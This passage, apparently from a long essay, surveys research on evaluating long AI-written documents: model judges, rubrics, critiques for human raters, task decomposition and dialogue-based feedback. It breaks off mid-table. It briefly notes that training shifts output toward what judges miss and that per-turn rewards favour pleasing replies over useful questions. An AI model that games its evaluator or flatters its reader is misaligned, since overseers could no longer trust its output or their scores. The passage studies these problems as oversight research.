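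*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of criteria to judge research reports. Of its 1,099 human-reviewed criteria, 776 apply to one report at a time, and most of those test whether the report does what the request requires. The other 323 compare two reports, and they include all 165 criteria on reasoning and synthesis and nearly all those on readability. Nine research systems each wrote 40 reports, and their overall scores ranged from 38 out of 100 for Qwen Deep Research to 83 for ChatGPT Deep Research. Kimi's reports scored highest for readability, but 12 points lower for reasoning than those of LongCat, the top system on reasoning.

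In a test of the method, people chose the better report in each of 80 pairs. Scores from the single-report criteria matched 77.5% of the human verdicts, comparisons matched 82.5%, and the two together matched 86.3%. But GPT-5.5 matched 83.8% when it read both reports and picked one without a rubric, and 80 pairs are too few to tell whether the rubrics helped.

Rubrics also test coverage better than they test argument. *RubricAtlas* (2026) collects the analyses that experts usually include in reports on a type of subject and checks which of them a new report completes. It leaves the validity of the argument out of its score because its general rules for judging validity need more testing.

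### LongJudgeBench

If a model can pick the better report without a rubric, a developer might skip the rubric and the claim checks altogether. Until recently there was little evidence on whether this works for long texts, because tests of model judges used outputs of a few hundred tokens. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, built a benchmark called LongJudgeBench with 1,966 outputs, averaging about 9,250 tokens. It covers five scenarios, each with judgments from experts or trained annotators:

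- **Deep research:** 200 plain-text reports in Chinese, and 640 in Chinese or English with their original tables, figures and layout.
- **Scientific surveys:** four surveys on each of 41 computer science topics, which two researchers ranked separately for structure and content.
- **Creative writing:** 263 pairs of stories, poems, scripts and other pieces.
- **Long-chain analysis:** 316 long pieces of reasoning, where the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right.
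- **Systematic reviews:** 90 comparisons of clinical reviews, in which eight graduate students with medical or biological training chose the more insightful one.

Chen and colleagues tested eight judges, made up of seven models, one of which ran both with and without reasoning. Each judge was tested in up to four settings: with only the request and the output, with a rubric added, with a reference added (such as an expert's report or the correct answer), and with both a rubric and a reference.

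Their main measure is accuracy over pairs. Suppose people give four flood reports scores of 8, 6, 6 and 3, and a judge gives them 9, 7, 5 and 5. Four reports make six pairs, and the judge gets four of them right, for an accuracy of 67%. It goes wrong by putting the second report above the third, which people had tied, and by tying the third with the fourth, when people had scored the third higher. A tie counts as correct only if people and the judge both have one, so a judge that often gives equal scores can fall below 50% without having the order backwards. For the long-chain analyses, accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. Refusals and documents too long for the judge count as errors.

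With no aids, average accuracy ranged from 39% for GPT-4o-mini to 61% for GLM-5.1. GPT-5.2, a generally much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, got only 46%. Ties don't fully explain this, because its rankings also correlated weakly with the human ones, at 0.13. When it had a rubric for the content of surveys, the correlation was −0.34, so it tended to rank the surveys in the opposite order from humans.

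The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight judges.

| Task | No aids | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports, plain text | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports, original layout | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Surveys, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Surveys, content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| Long-chain analysis | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
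| Clinical reviews, insight | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

References greatly improved the judges' accuracy when they contained the right answer. Rubrics helped most with plain-text research reports, where they raised accuracy to 71%. The experts who scored those reports agreed with each other about 68% of the time, although the judges had the easier task of matching the experts' average. Elsewhere, the aids helped little or made the judges less accurate. Rubrics lowered accuracy on the content of surveys by 9 points, and nothing helped the judges assess insight in clinical reviews. The highest average accuracy for any judge and setting was 67%, for Qwen3-Max with references. That average excludes creative writing, which had no references.

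Some judges were also sensitive to the order of the two texts. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the clinical reviews, GPT-5.2 chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Kimi-K2.6 did so in 23% of the clinical review pairs and 11% of the creative writing pairs.

They also sorted the outputs in each dataset by length, which bears on the third premise, at least for model readers. The four stronger judges were less accurate on longer outputs for the surveys, the long-chain analyses and the research reports with their original layout, but not for creative writing or clinical reviews. Longer documents differ from shorter ones in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of length, but it counts against a general rule that longer texts are harder to judge.

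One failure resembles a mistake a hurried person might make. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The 12,000-token answer covered the software in detail but gave the orientation only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave the answer 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87.

### Results with newer judges

Most of these judges are now several generations old, and newer results are better. Chen and colleagues also ran a competition on 640 research reports, apparently the same set as the one with the original layouts but with different human scores. The best entry used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a rubric to score one quality at a time, and its overall accuracy was 78%. Its team found that reordering the rubric's criteria changed the scores far more than rerunning the judge did, so they averaged the scores from two orders. Another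 team scored about twenty criteria separately, partly to avoid ties.

The 78% is somewhat inflated, because people started from a model's draft scores for every quality except readability, where the best accuracy was 69%. But the drafts don't fully explain the pattern, since accuracy was even lower for following instructions, at 64%, where people also started from draft scores.

GPT-5.5's 84% in *CompareDR* is the best recent result for a judge reading whole reports without a rubric. Some of the pairs were easy because Wu, Zhu and colleagues deliberately included reports with very different scores. Their combined method missed all seven pairs that people had called ties. Model judges have the same trouble with shorter answers. For *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 7,323 comparisons of answers of about 250 to 300 words, each with a reference answer that experts had checked.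 People with doctorates chose the right verdict 80% of the time, while the best automatic method, OpenAI's o1-mini, did so 61% of the time. The models they examined recognised at most 15% of the ties. These models were from 2024 and 2025, but the answers they judged were only about a page long and came with a good answer for comparison.

Choosing between two systems' reports is also easier than noticing that one report has got worse. Wu, Zhu and colleagues made a better, a worse and an equally good version of each of 40 reports. Their method recognised 32 of the 40 improvements but only 19 of the 40 deteriorations, even though they had used these same reports to set its threshold for a tie. This matters for training because a developer compares several attempts by the same model at the same request, and those attempts are probably more alike than reports from two competing companies.

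The reward models that developers traditionally use for training judge research reports less accurately than general models do. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested both on pairs of reports of similar length. Seven large general models picked the better report 75% to 92% of the time, while reward models that assign a score, as InstructGPT's did, did so 59% to 68% of the time. None of these reward models had trained on research reports, so a developer could presumably improve their results. The benchmark's correct verdicts came from other model judges, and people then removed cases where they completely disagreed. The general models may therefore have had an advantage, since agreeing with another model's verdict counted as being correct.

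The most encouraging comparison between model judges and experts used short texts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas for qualities such as novelty and soundness. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other, and GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, so on this task the model was as good a stand-in for an expert as another expert would be. Stronger model judges generally agreed with the experts more. Soundness was the hardest quality for both models and experts to judge. A research idea takes only a few minutes to read, so the result is little evidence of how well models judge reports.

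### Critiques for human raters

A developer can also keep human raters and have a model point out faults for them. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported problems that weren't there. People working with the model reported fewer of these false problems than the model alone.

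This only works if the rater can tell a good critique from a bad one, and newer studies cast doubt on that. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model's judgments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the judgments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They caught 51% of the false reports of something that wasn't in the video, but only 40% of the omissions. If a model made 100 judgments about the flood report and 10 were wrong, reviewers like these would catch about 4 of the errors and object to 9 of the 90 correct judgments.

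The form of the help also matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ways of helping people decide whether a sentence was factually right. People who saw only search results did no better than people with no help. When they also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they were right in 86% of the cases where the assistant was right. But showing the verdict along with other information also made people follow it when it was wrong.

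*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same problem on 122 questions the model was unsure about. Seeing the model's two leading answers helped people a lot on the 46 questions it had got right, but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it had got wrong, where a developer most wants an independent human opinion. People who instead answered smaller sub-questions, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show this pattern.

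A critique of the flood report would therefore be safer if it showed the rater where to look without giving a verdict. The rater can check a claim like "Chapter 4 gives a capacity for the Mill Lane pumps without a source" in a minute, but "Chapter 4 is unreliable" gives them nothing specific to check.

### What human readers still have to do

Developers already score long reports with claim checks, rubrics and model judges, so premise 2 is false if it means that a person must read every document a developer scores. The best judges agree with people often enough to be useful, but researchers know this only because they compared the judges with people. People now read reports to test the judges instead of to score every report, and this takes far less reading. At the average reading speed, comparing 80 pairs of 15,000-word reports takes 168 hours, while the 10,000 such comparisons that might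 go into a reward model would take 21,000 hours.

A developer can't do those 168 hours of work just once. LongJudgeBench shows that a judge can do well on one kind of document and badly on another, so good results on market research don't establish that it can assess flood reports. Training also shifts a model's output towards whatever the judge fails to notice, as it does with human raters. A judge that agreed with people at the start of training may no longer agree with them at the end, so someone has to read the new reports to check.

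Testing judges this way is also limited because a judge that agrees perfectly with hurried readers will miss what they miss. *CompareDR* may show this. Its method can look up important claims in outside sources before giving a verdict, but it agreed with people on 69 of 80 pairs both with and without the results. Perhaps the facts rarely decided which report was better. Or perhaps the people hadn't checked the facts, in which case a judge would get no credit for checking them. LongJudgeBench has a similar limit. The annotators of its 640 research reports looked at organisation, presentation and bias but didn't exhaustively check the facts, so a judge could match them on every pair and still miss an invented pump capacity.

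Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing a judge on documents with known faults. An engineer can change a wall height in a document or delete a pumping station from it, and a good judge should then prefer the original, regardless of which version a hurried reader would choose. This requires one careful expert instead of many ordinary readers, but it tests only for faults the expert thought of.

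The official, by contrast, has only one report, so learning that it is better than another wouldn't help. A claim checker could at least list sentences to look into, but it would leave out the recommendation, and the official would still have to decide whether that makes sense for the town.

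## Dividing the task into a tree of smaller tasks

Claim checks and rubrics split a finished document into parts to judge it. A developer can also split the task before the model starts, so that each piece is small enough for a person to do or judge. Researchers call this decomposition. In its simplest form, a rule or plan fixes the parts, and no person directs the division as the work goes on.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, whose 2021 project on summarising books is the classic example, describe the general procedure. Given a task, a model either answers it or generates a simpler task whose answer it needs. In their illustration, a model writing a research report on climate change interventions might first need a list of the most promising ones, and to make that list it might need to find out how effective it is to reduce food waste. The model generates these smaller tasks one at a time, so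 a later task can depend on an earlier answer.

The tasks form a tree with the original task at the top. A leaf task has no tasks below it, so the model does it directly. In a composition task, the model combines the answers to the tasks below it. The height of a task is the number of steps down to the farthest leaf below it, so leaves have height 0. Its depth is the number of steps up to the original task, which has depth 0.

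### Summarising a novel from the leaves up

Summarising suits this method because an ordinary program can divide the task. If a passage is short enough, the model summarises it. If not, the program cuts it into chunks, and the model summarises each chunk and then summarises the summaries. Wu and colleagues needed something like this because their GPT-3-family models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at once.

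A novel of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens. With the chunk sizes and length limits that Wu and colleagues used, it would go through the tree roughly like this:

| Height | Tasks | What each task takes in | Longest summary allowed | All summaries together, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 222 | 600 tokens of the novel | 128 tokens | 28,400 tokens |
| 1 | 19 | about 12 summaries | 192 tokens | 3,600 tokens |
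| 2 | 3 | 6 or 7 summaries | 384 tokens | 1,150 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | 3 summaries | 384 tokens | 384 tokens |

The last line is the novel's summary, which is at most about 290 words long. Only the 222 leaf tasks use the novel's own text.

A page from the middle of a novel makes little sense by itself, so the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same depth as will fit. When it summarises the 150th chunk, for example, it has the text of that chunk and the summaries of the chunks just before it.

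Wu and colleagues trained the model with the usual demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning, but on single tasks in the tree. They rewarded each task separately and passed no reward from one task to another. Their labellers judged a summary only against the text that the model had received, which for a composition task was other summaries rather than the novel.

Wu and colleagues started with the leaves, because composition tasks use the model's own summaries as input. Bad leaf summaries would have wasted labellers' time higher up, and labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Once the leaf summaries looked reasonable, the researchers added the first task at height 1, and later the rest of the tree. That last stage helped little. A model trained on only the first height-1 task and its leaves did about as well on whole books, and the last large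 model trained on the full tree was worse than the one before it, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

The method saved a lot of labour. Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, which is more than 50 times as long as one task in the tree. A comparison at a leaf took under two minutes. In the time labellers spent on 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

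People still had to read whole books to judge the summaries of them, though. Two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the models hadn't seen in training. Each wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other labeller's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, which human summaries sometimes scored too. Wu and colleagues count about 5% of the model's summaries as matching human quality. On average, the model's summaries were clearly worse than people's. They also scored lower than the model's work on any of the separate tasks, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next.

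### Missing context

Dividing the task caused some of the mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, and the model reported a proposal of marriage, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* left out his presidency. Wu and colleagues also worry about mysteries, in which a detail looks trivial until the last chapter, and about slow changes such as growing resentment, which an author may build from hints too small for any chapter summary to mention.

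More training of the same kind wouldn't obviously fix this. If a leaf summary omits a clue, a labeller who sees only the summaries can't know it is missing, and so won't penalize a composition that lacks it. Wu and colleagues wanted to let labellers and models consult the book at every level, but their models couldn't take in enough text at once.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, did something close to it, though without human labellers. They had Llama 3.1 models summarise court records and novels of over 100,000 tokens, and found ways to add passages from the source each time the model merged summaries. For one novel, they checked every claim in the summaries by hand. With supporting passages, 72.7% of claims were correct, compared with 59.1% for ordinary merging. The percentages fit summaries of 22 claims each, which would make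 the difference three claims. Summaries made with supporting passages also scored higher in an automatic comparison with expert summaries of 194 novels, but only by 45.6 to 42.2. When the passages replaced the summaries, the result was worse than ordinary merging, because the model focused on minor scenes.

### Writing has no source text

Summarising a novel has an advantage over writing one because the novel already exists and limits what a correct summary can contain. Two people who summarise chapters 4 and 19 without talking to each other will agree about the heroine's age as long as both are accurate, but if they had to write those chapters that way, each would have to make up an age.

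The flood report falls somewhere between the two. Two accurate chapters will give the same height for the east wall, because that figure is in the council's records. But they may differ on which wall the council should raise first, because no record settles that.

A tree for writing also runs in the opposite direction, from the plan for the whole document down to the text at the leaves. Anything that must be consistent between two leaves has to be in the plan or be passed from the first leaf to the second.

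### Outline first, then sections

*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind for writing stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. GPT-3 turned a premise into a setting, up to three characters and a three-point outline. It then wrote four passages for each point, each time using the relevant parts of the plan, a summary of recent events and the text just before the new passage. Smaller models picked the most coherent of several candidates for each passage, and a last step looked for contradictions and corrected them.

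Crowdworkers compared the planned stories with stories that GPT-3 had simply continued from the premise, and judged the plot coherent in 60.0% of the planned stories and 45.7% of the others. When the researchers removed the plan but kept the later steps, the share judged coherent fell from 63.3% to 46.7%. But GPT-3 could process only about 1,000 tokens at a time in these tests, so without a plan it soon had no information about how the story began. The plan helped partly by making up for this limit, and current models need that help much less.

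In one of the stories, the outline has the heroine, Shannon, fall in love with Jaxon. An early passage instead makes Jaxon the boyfriend of Shannon's friend Hannah. Later passages follow the outline again, so Shannon and Jaxon fall in love, but nothing in the story explains what happened to his relationship with Hannah.

Developers can also train a model to plan. *Integrating Planning into Single-Turn Long-Form Text Generation* (2024) reports that models trained on outlining tasks wrote better long documents in a single pass, even when the prompt didn't ask for an outline.

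### Several roles in one pipeline

*Agents' Room* (Huot, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) divided story writing among nine roles, each a Gemini 1.5 Flash model with its own instructions. Four planned the story's conflict, characters, setting and plot. Five wrote its exposition, rising action, climax, falling action and resolution. The roles worked in a fixed order and added their output to a shared scratchpad that later roles could use.

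People with a background in writing made 9,900 comparisons of stories for 55 requests. They preferred stories produced by the five writing roles to those the model wrote in a single pass, but ranked human stories highest. Versions with the planning roles and only one writer did poorly, while the version with the writing roles and no planners was among the best. The pipeline's stories were more repetitive and much longer, at about 3,000 words against 1,200 for a single pass. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the preference, since raters chose the longer story in only about 51% of pairs.

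So writing in sections helped in 2024, at least with a small model that otherwise stopped early. Ma, Yang and colleagues (*MUSE*, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and got a different result. They rebuilt Agents' Room and three other pipelines and ran them on 58 novel-writing requests from WritingBench. They also counted contradictions with a test from *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Their own pipeline, MUSE, uses rules from Robert McKee's screenwriting manual *Story*. It plans the premise, characters, climax and scenes, has separate models act out the characters, writes each scene in a fresh session, and sends weak scenes back for revision.

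| Model | Quality: one pass | Quality: Agents' Room | Quality: MUSE | Contradictions per 10,000 words: one pass | Contradictions: Agents' Room | Contradictions: MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 72.5 | 88.4 | 0.52 | 10.52 | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.1 | 75.1 | 87.2 | 0.20 | 3.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 87.2 | 0.19 | 2.72 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 89.2 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 2.12 |

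All four older pipelines scored lower on quality than the same model writing in one pass, and produced more contradictions. MUSE scored higher on quality, but with every model it also produced more contradictions than a single pass, and with GPT-5.5 it produced about 30 times as many. A plausible reason is that each scene's writer receives selected facts and the end of the previous scene instead of the whole story, though Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

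These results should be discounted somewhat because Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the judging and no person read the stories. Ma and colleagues also rebuilt the rival systems themselves, and flaws in their versions could have lowered those systems' scores. On a separate rubric for storytelling craft, Agents' Room beat a single pass with three of the four models, though only narrowly with Opus 4.7. Still, the increase in contradictions is large and appears with every model and every pipeline, as one would expect if dividing the work makes it harder to keep the facts consistent.

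### Sound chapters and a dangerous report

Premise 6 of the argument for dialogue is that good turns add up to a good document. Similarly, a fixed tree works only if good sections add up to a good document, and it is easy to construct a case where they don't.

Suppose a model outlines the flood report and writes each chapter separately. The chapter on walls recommends raising the east wall between April and September. Contractors will have to open the wall to do this, which is safe because the Mill Lane pumps can clear any water that gets in. The chapter on pumps recommends replacing the Mill Lane pumps between April and September, which is safe because the east wall keeps the river out. The wall will cost £1.4 million and the pumps £1.1 million, and each chapter correctly notes that its own project is within the council's budget of £2 million.

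An engineer who reviewed either chapter alone could reasonably approve it, but a council that followed both would overspend by half a million pounds and go through the summer with neither a wall nor pumps. If raters scored the chapters one at a time, as Wu and colleagues' labellers scored summaries, both would score well, and adding raters would only make those high scores more certain.

The number of possible conflicts rises quickly with the number of parts. A report with 5 sections has 10 pairs of sections, and one with 20 has 190. If each pair had a 1% chance of conflicting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 10% in the first report and 85% in the second. Real documents probably have fewer conflicts than this, because most sections have little to do with each other. When Li and colleagues had single models write stories of up to about 10,000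 words, contradictions increased roughly in proportion to length. If every pair of passages were equally likely to conflict, they would have increased with the square of length.

But the two halves of a contradiction are often far apart. In Li and colleagues' stories, they were separated on average by 31% of the story for contradictions about geography and 30% for contradictions about dates. In the flood report, that would be about 4,500 words, or several chapters. Checking each chapter only against the one before would miss most errors like these.

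### Repairs and the evidence for them

A shared outline could prevent the clash over the wall and the pumps by scheduling the pumps for one year and the wall for the next, but only if whoever writes it notices that each job depends on the other. That may not become clear until someone works out the details. There is fairly good evidence that outlines improve plot and general quality. Besides the *Re3* result, removing the design stages from MUSE lowered its craft score by 6.4 points out of 100, the largest drop from removing any component. But Ma and colleagues didn't report how many contradictions the version without an outline had.

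A good outline does not guarantee a good text. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) scored outlines and finished writing separately for seven methods and found that the two rankings matched only moderately. No method was best at every length. The evidence is weak because Song scored only a handful of finished texts and used the same model as writer and judge.

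Another repair is to give the model all the earlier text when it writes each section. Bai and colleagues tested this in *LongWriter*, where they used GPT-4o to write long demonstrations. They compared writing the sections in order this way with writing them in parallel from the same outline. For requests of 4,000 to 20,000 words, the quality score was 87.5 in order and 80.9 in parallel, with the largest drop in coherence. GPT-4o was also the judge, but it judged both versions, so this is the cleanest evidence for any of the repairs.

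In the flood report, the writer of the pumps chapter would then know that the wall will be open all summer, and could postpone the pump work to the following year. This only lets later chapters adjust to earlier ones, though. If the pumps can't wait, the wall work has to be rescheduled, but the chapter on walls is already finished.

The remaining option is a final pass over the whole document, which can change any chapter. *Re3*'s correction step made no measurable difference to readers. Yang and colleagues checked only facts about characters, such as age or occupation, because they say comparing every statement with every other produces too many false alarms. Even then, their detector did only modestly better than chance, and the model that made the corrections sometimes introduced unwanted changes. In MUSE, removing the review stages lowered the quality score by 1.4 points and the craft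 score by 3.0, but again there is no count of contradictions.

Automatic checkers have improved since *Re3*. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories, and their checker, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, found 55% of them. About 88% of the errors it flagged were ones they had planted. Two professional novelists found 17%, but they read all 200 stories in two days for a dollar a story, so they must have been skimming. Their result is probably a fair guide to what an official with a free afternoon would find, but it is unfair to careful readers. If the checker also misses nearly half of the contradictions in ordinary stories, Ma and colleagues' counts are too low.

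A final pass also offsets some of the work the tree saved, because a person or model has to read all 15,000 words again. But looking for contradictions is a narrower job than judging quality, and if the checker quotes both conflicting passages, a person can settle each case in about a minute.

### Which tasks can be divided

Wu and colleagues leave open how many natural tasks can be divided this way. They suggest that a model could learn where to divide a task instead of following a fixed rule, which might keep the request for a dance in the same piece as the ball where it happens. They doubt this would help when the important information is spread thinly through the whole book.

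Wu and colleagues trained their model on people's judgments of single tasks in the tree. *Re3* and MUSE ran existing models with elaborate instructions, and Huot and colleagues trained their roles on pieces of human-written stories. None of these studies tested whether rewarding a model for good sections, one at a time, teaches it to write good documents. The book summaries come closest to a test, and their scores were lower for whole books than for the parts.

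Some of the flood report would divide well. One task could list the pumps and another could describe the walls, without either having access to the other's work, because the council's records keep them consistent. The recommendation is harder to divide because it depends on the state of the pumps, the state of the walls, the budget and the order of the work together. A leaf task that covers only the pumps can't make it. If a composition task receives only summaries, they may omit the fact that replacing the pumps means switching them off for six months.

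## Dividing the work into a dialogue

In a fixed tree, someone has to decide how to split up the flood report before anyone has read any of it. If the outline leaves out the order in which the council should do the work, the chapters probably will too. In a dialogue, the official reads each piece as it arrives and can change the plan for the rest. The case for dialogue depends on premise 5, that a person can judge and correct short turns one at a time.

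### What the person adds

The official knows things that the model can't look up. Perhaps the council has privately ruled out moving anyone from the east quarter, or nobody in the town hall trusts the 2009 survey. The official could put some of this in the first request, but will think of the rest only when a draft gets it wrong.

Suppose the report depends on five such facts: who will read it, how much the council can spend, how many years ahead to plan, which survey to use, and whether relocating homes is an option. If, for illustration, the model guesses each one correctly 70% of the time, it gets all five right only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The other 83% of reports start from at least one wrong assumption, and the official may read thousands of words before noticing. A careful official would state some of these facts at the start, but if the model lists its assumptions before writing,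 the official can correct them in a minute or two.

Early corrections also take less work. Taking the removed embankment off a list of defences is quick, but in a finished report the embankment may also appear in the cost table and the recommendation.

Dialogue leaves the amount of reading unchanged. If the report arrives as ten chapters of 1,500 words, the official still needs 63 minutes to read them all once, and longer if any need redrafting. But a developer can get more comparisons from the same amount of a rater's time. In the 126 minutes it takes to compare two complete drafts, a rater can instead compare two versions of each chapter, which gives ten comparisons rather than one, each tied to a particular chapter. This makes credit assignment easier, but it replaces a judgment about the whole report with ten judgments about its parts.

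### How Anthropic collected comparisons

Anthropic's first published work on assistants used this kind of interface. Askell and colleagues described it in 2021, and Bai and colleagues used a similar one to collect training data in 2022. A worker typed a request, picked one of the model's two replies, and continued the conversation from there with a follow-up question or further instructions. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, so the first batch of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons came from roughly 11,000 conversations.

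The workers' instructions are online in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, posted by jareddk. They tell workers to treat the AI like a friend or an expert and to point out any mistakes it makes in their next message. The first sample task is to write an essay from bullet points.

Bai and colleagues give two reasons for choosing dialogue. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules, so they wanted tasks that felt natural and familiar. People can also do almost any text-based task in a chat, pasting in source material where necessary.

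These reasons don't include the difficulty of judging long documents. Askell and colleagues don't give it as a reason either, and their interface accepted requests and replies of almost any length. Both projects are precedents for judging one turn at a time, but neither group proposed it as a remedy for that problem. Bai and colleagues also kept replies short, limiting each to 128 tokens, or a little under 100 words, in most of their reinforcement learning.

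### Drafting and revising

Before training on feedback, Askell and colleagues steered their models with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations that showed how an assistant should behave. In one, a person asks for an essay based on three bullet points: the US space programme was good for technology, it led to inventions such as smaller computers, and the moon landing was inspiring. The assistant writes about 70 words, and the person then asks it to focus on the practical side, including industry and corporations, and on how often people overlook this. The second draft, of about 130 words, adds miniaturised computers and students who go on to found technology companies.

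Nothing in the bullet points suggested that the practical side mattered most, and one of them was about inspiration. The person seems to have worked out what they wanted by reading a draft that didn't match it. In another conversation, someone wants code to flatten a nested data structure, and the assistant asks which character should separate the combined names before it writes anything. So the prompt contains examples of both drafting first and asking first.

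A rewritten 70-word essay takes almost no time to read, but a complete new draft of the flood report would take another hour. For long documents, a model should be able to change one passage and leave the rest alone. Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta trained a model called PEER to do this in 2022. It learned from Wikipedia's edit histories, which show a passage before and after each edit, along with the editor's comment on why they made it. PEER could propose a change, make it, explain it and then propose another, so it imitated how people improve a document as well as the finished text.

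As with ordinary demonstrations, the model copies people's poor edits along with their good ones. Wikipedia editors also work towards a shared public idea of a good article, but the official's aims are partly private, and the model can't learn them from the edit history of someone else's document.

### How well people judged short replies

Even short replies can be hard to judge, though they should be easier than long reports. In Anthropic's early results, researchers agreed with crowdworkers on the better reply in only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, where chance would give 50%. If the two groups were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, each was right about three quarters of the time.

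Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with similar projects. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set. They had also let workers decide what "helpful" meant, so some of the disagreement was probably about taste. The experts in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time about whole pieces of professional work. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but those experts knew their field and took much longer over each comparison, which may affect agreement more than the length of the text does.

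Askell and colleagues found an earlier hint of the same problem. In their tests, workers preferred a model with 52 billion parameters to one with 13 billion only about 55% of the time. The researchers attributed this narrow margin to the workers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly, rather than to the models being almost equally capable.

There is some evidence that judgments hold up as a conversation gets longer. Bai and colleagues' reward model predicted workers' choices slightly better on the first exchange than on later ones, where its accuracy was nearly constant. If workers' choices had become more random, they should have become harder to predict. But Bai and colleagues found that choosing between replies got harder as conversations became more sophisticated. A conversation about flood defences would be fairly sophisticated, and a 1,500-word chapter is about fifteen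 times as long as the longest replies in their training.

Readers can miss mistakes even in short replies, as the workers who approved broken links did. Someone also asked where the word "gaol" comes from, and the trained model gave a fluent two-sentence answer with some subtle errors. Bai and colleagues think most readers would need a reference book to find them. They warn that once a model's errors are subtle enough, people giving feedback no longer penalise them properly.

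Premise 5 also covers correcting, which is a different skill from judging. The official may be unable to tell which of two chapters on pumps is more accurate, yet know that the Mill Lane station closed in 2019. Such a correction contains far more information than a choice between two replies. Anthropic's early training made little direct use of this information. The correction became part of the conversation that the next reply had to answer, but the reward model learned from the choices. The main exception was that some workers could edit a reply, and Anthropic then recorded the edited version as better than the original. This affected less than 10% of the last batch of data.

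### Replies that please now

Even if people judge every turn well, rewarding a model one turn at a time may teach it the wrong thing. If the official asks for the chapter on walls, a complete, confident chapter will probably please them more than a question about whether the pumps will be running during the wall work. But the question might prevent the report from recommending that the council take the wall and the pumps out of service in the same summer.

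Bai and colleagues' training was limited to one reply at a time. Each prompt was a conversation that ended with a message from the person, and the model wrote one reply and received one score for it. The score reflected the earlier conversation but not what happened afterwards. The researchers hoped to train over several turns in future, but noted that this would require another model to write the person's side.

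Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) make the objection more precise in *COLLABLLM*. They argue that a model can maximise the sum of its scores for individual turns without getting the best final result. In their example, someone writes an article with a model that drafts the introduction and conclusion separately. Each may be helpful on its own, but the finished article may be incoherent.

A rater who thinks ahead could avoid some of this. Workers in Anthropic's interface had to continue from the reply they chose, so they had a reason to prefer a question that would lead to a better essay. Askell and colleagues also defined helpfulness to include asking relevant follow-up questions. But most of the data came from workers paid by the task, which encouraged them to finish conversations quickly, and a question makes a conversation longer.

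The worker also has to guess how each reply will affect later turns, because they never see how the conversation would have continued from the reply they rejected. A worker who chooses between two replies at each of ten turns sees only one of 1,024 possible conversations.

### Scoring a reply by its consequences

CollabLLM, the training method that Wu, Galley and colleagues developed, replaces this guesswork with simulation. For each candidate reply, one language model plays the person and another plays the assistant, and they continue the conversation several times. The score of a reply depends on how those conversations turn out:

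reward for a reply = average, over possible continuations, of the score of the whole conversation

score of the whole conversation = task score + experience score

The task score measures how well the conversation achieved the person's goal. For a document, it measures how similar the final text is to a reference document. The experience score is meant to capture how pleasant and efficient the conversation was:

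experience score = model judge's score − the smaller of (λ × number of tokens) and 1

The judge scores qualities such as engagement from 0 to 1. The other term penalises conversations for how much the person must read and write. For documents, Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, so 2,000 tokens bring a penalty of 0.2, and the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 10,000 tokens. A conversation that produced the flood report would contain at least 20,000 tokens, so the penalty would no longer discourage unnecessary text unless the developer lowered λ.

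Nobody can simulate every possible continuation, so Wu and colleagues sample three and average their scores. Each continuation runs for at most two more turns, a limit they call the window.

For example, suppose the official asks for one page about the flood defences for residents. The official wants the page to urge people to prepare, but hasn't mentioned this. The model can either write a draft now, which will turn out to be too reassuring, or ask what tone the page should have. With invented scores, the simulated continuations might look like this:

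| First reply | What happens next | Task score | Token penalty | Judge's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
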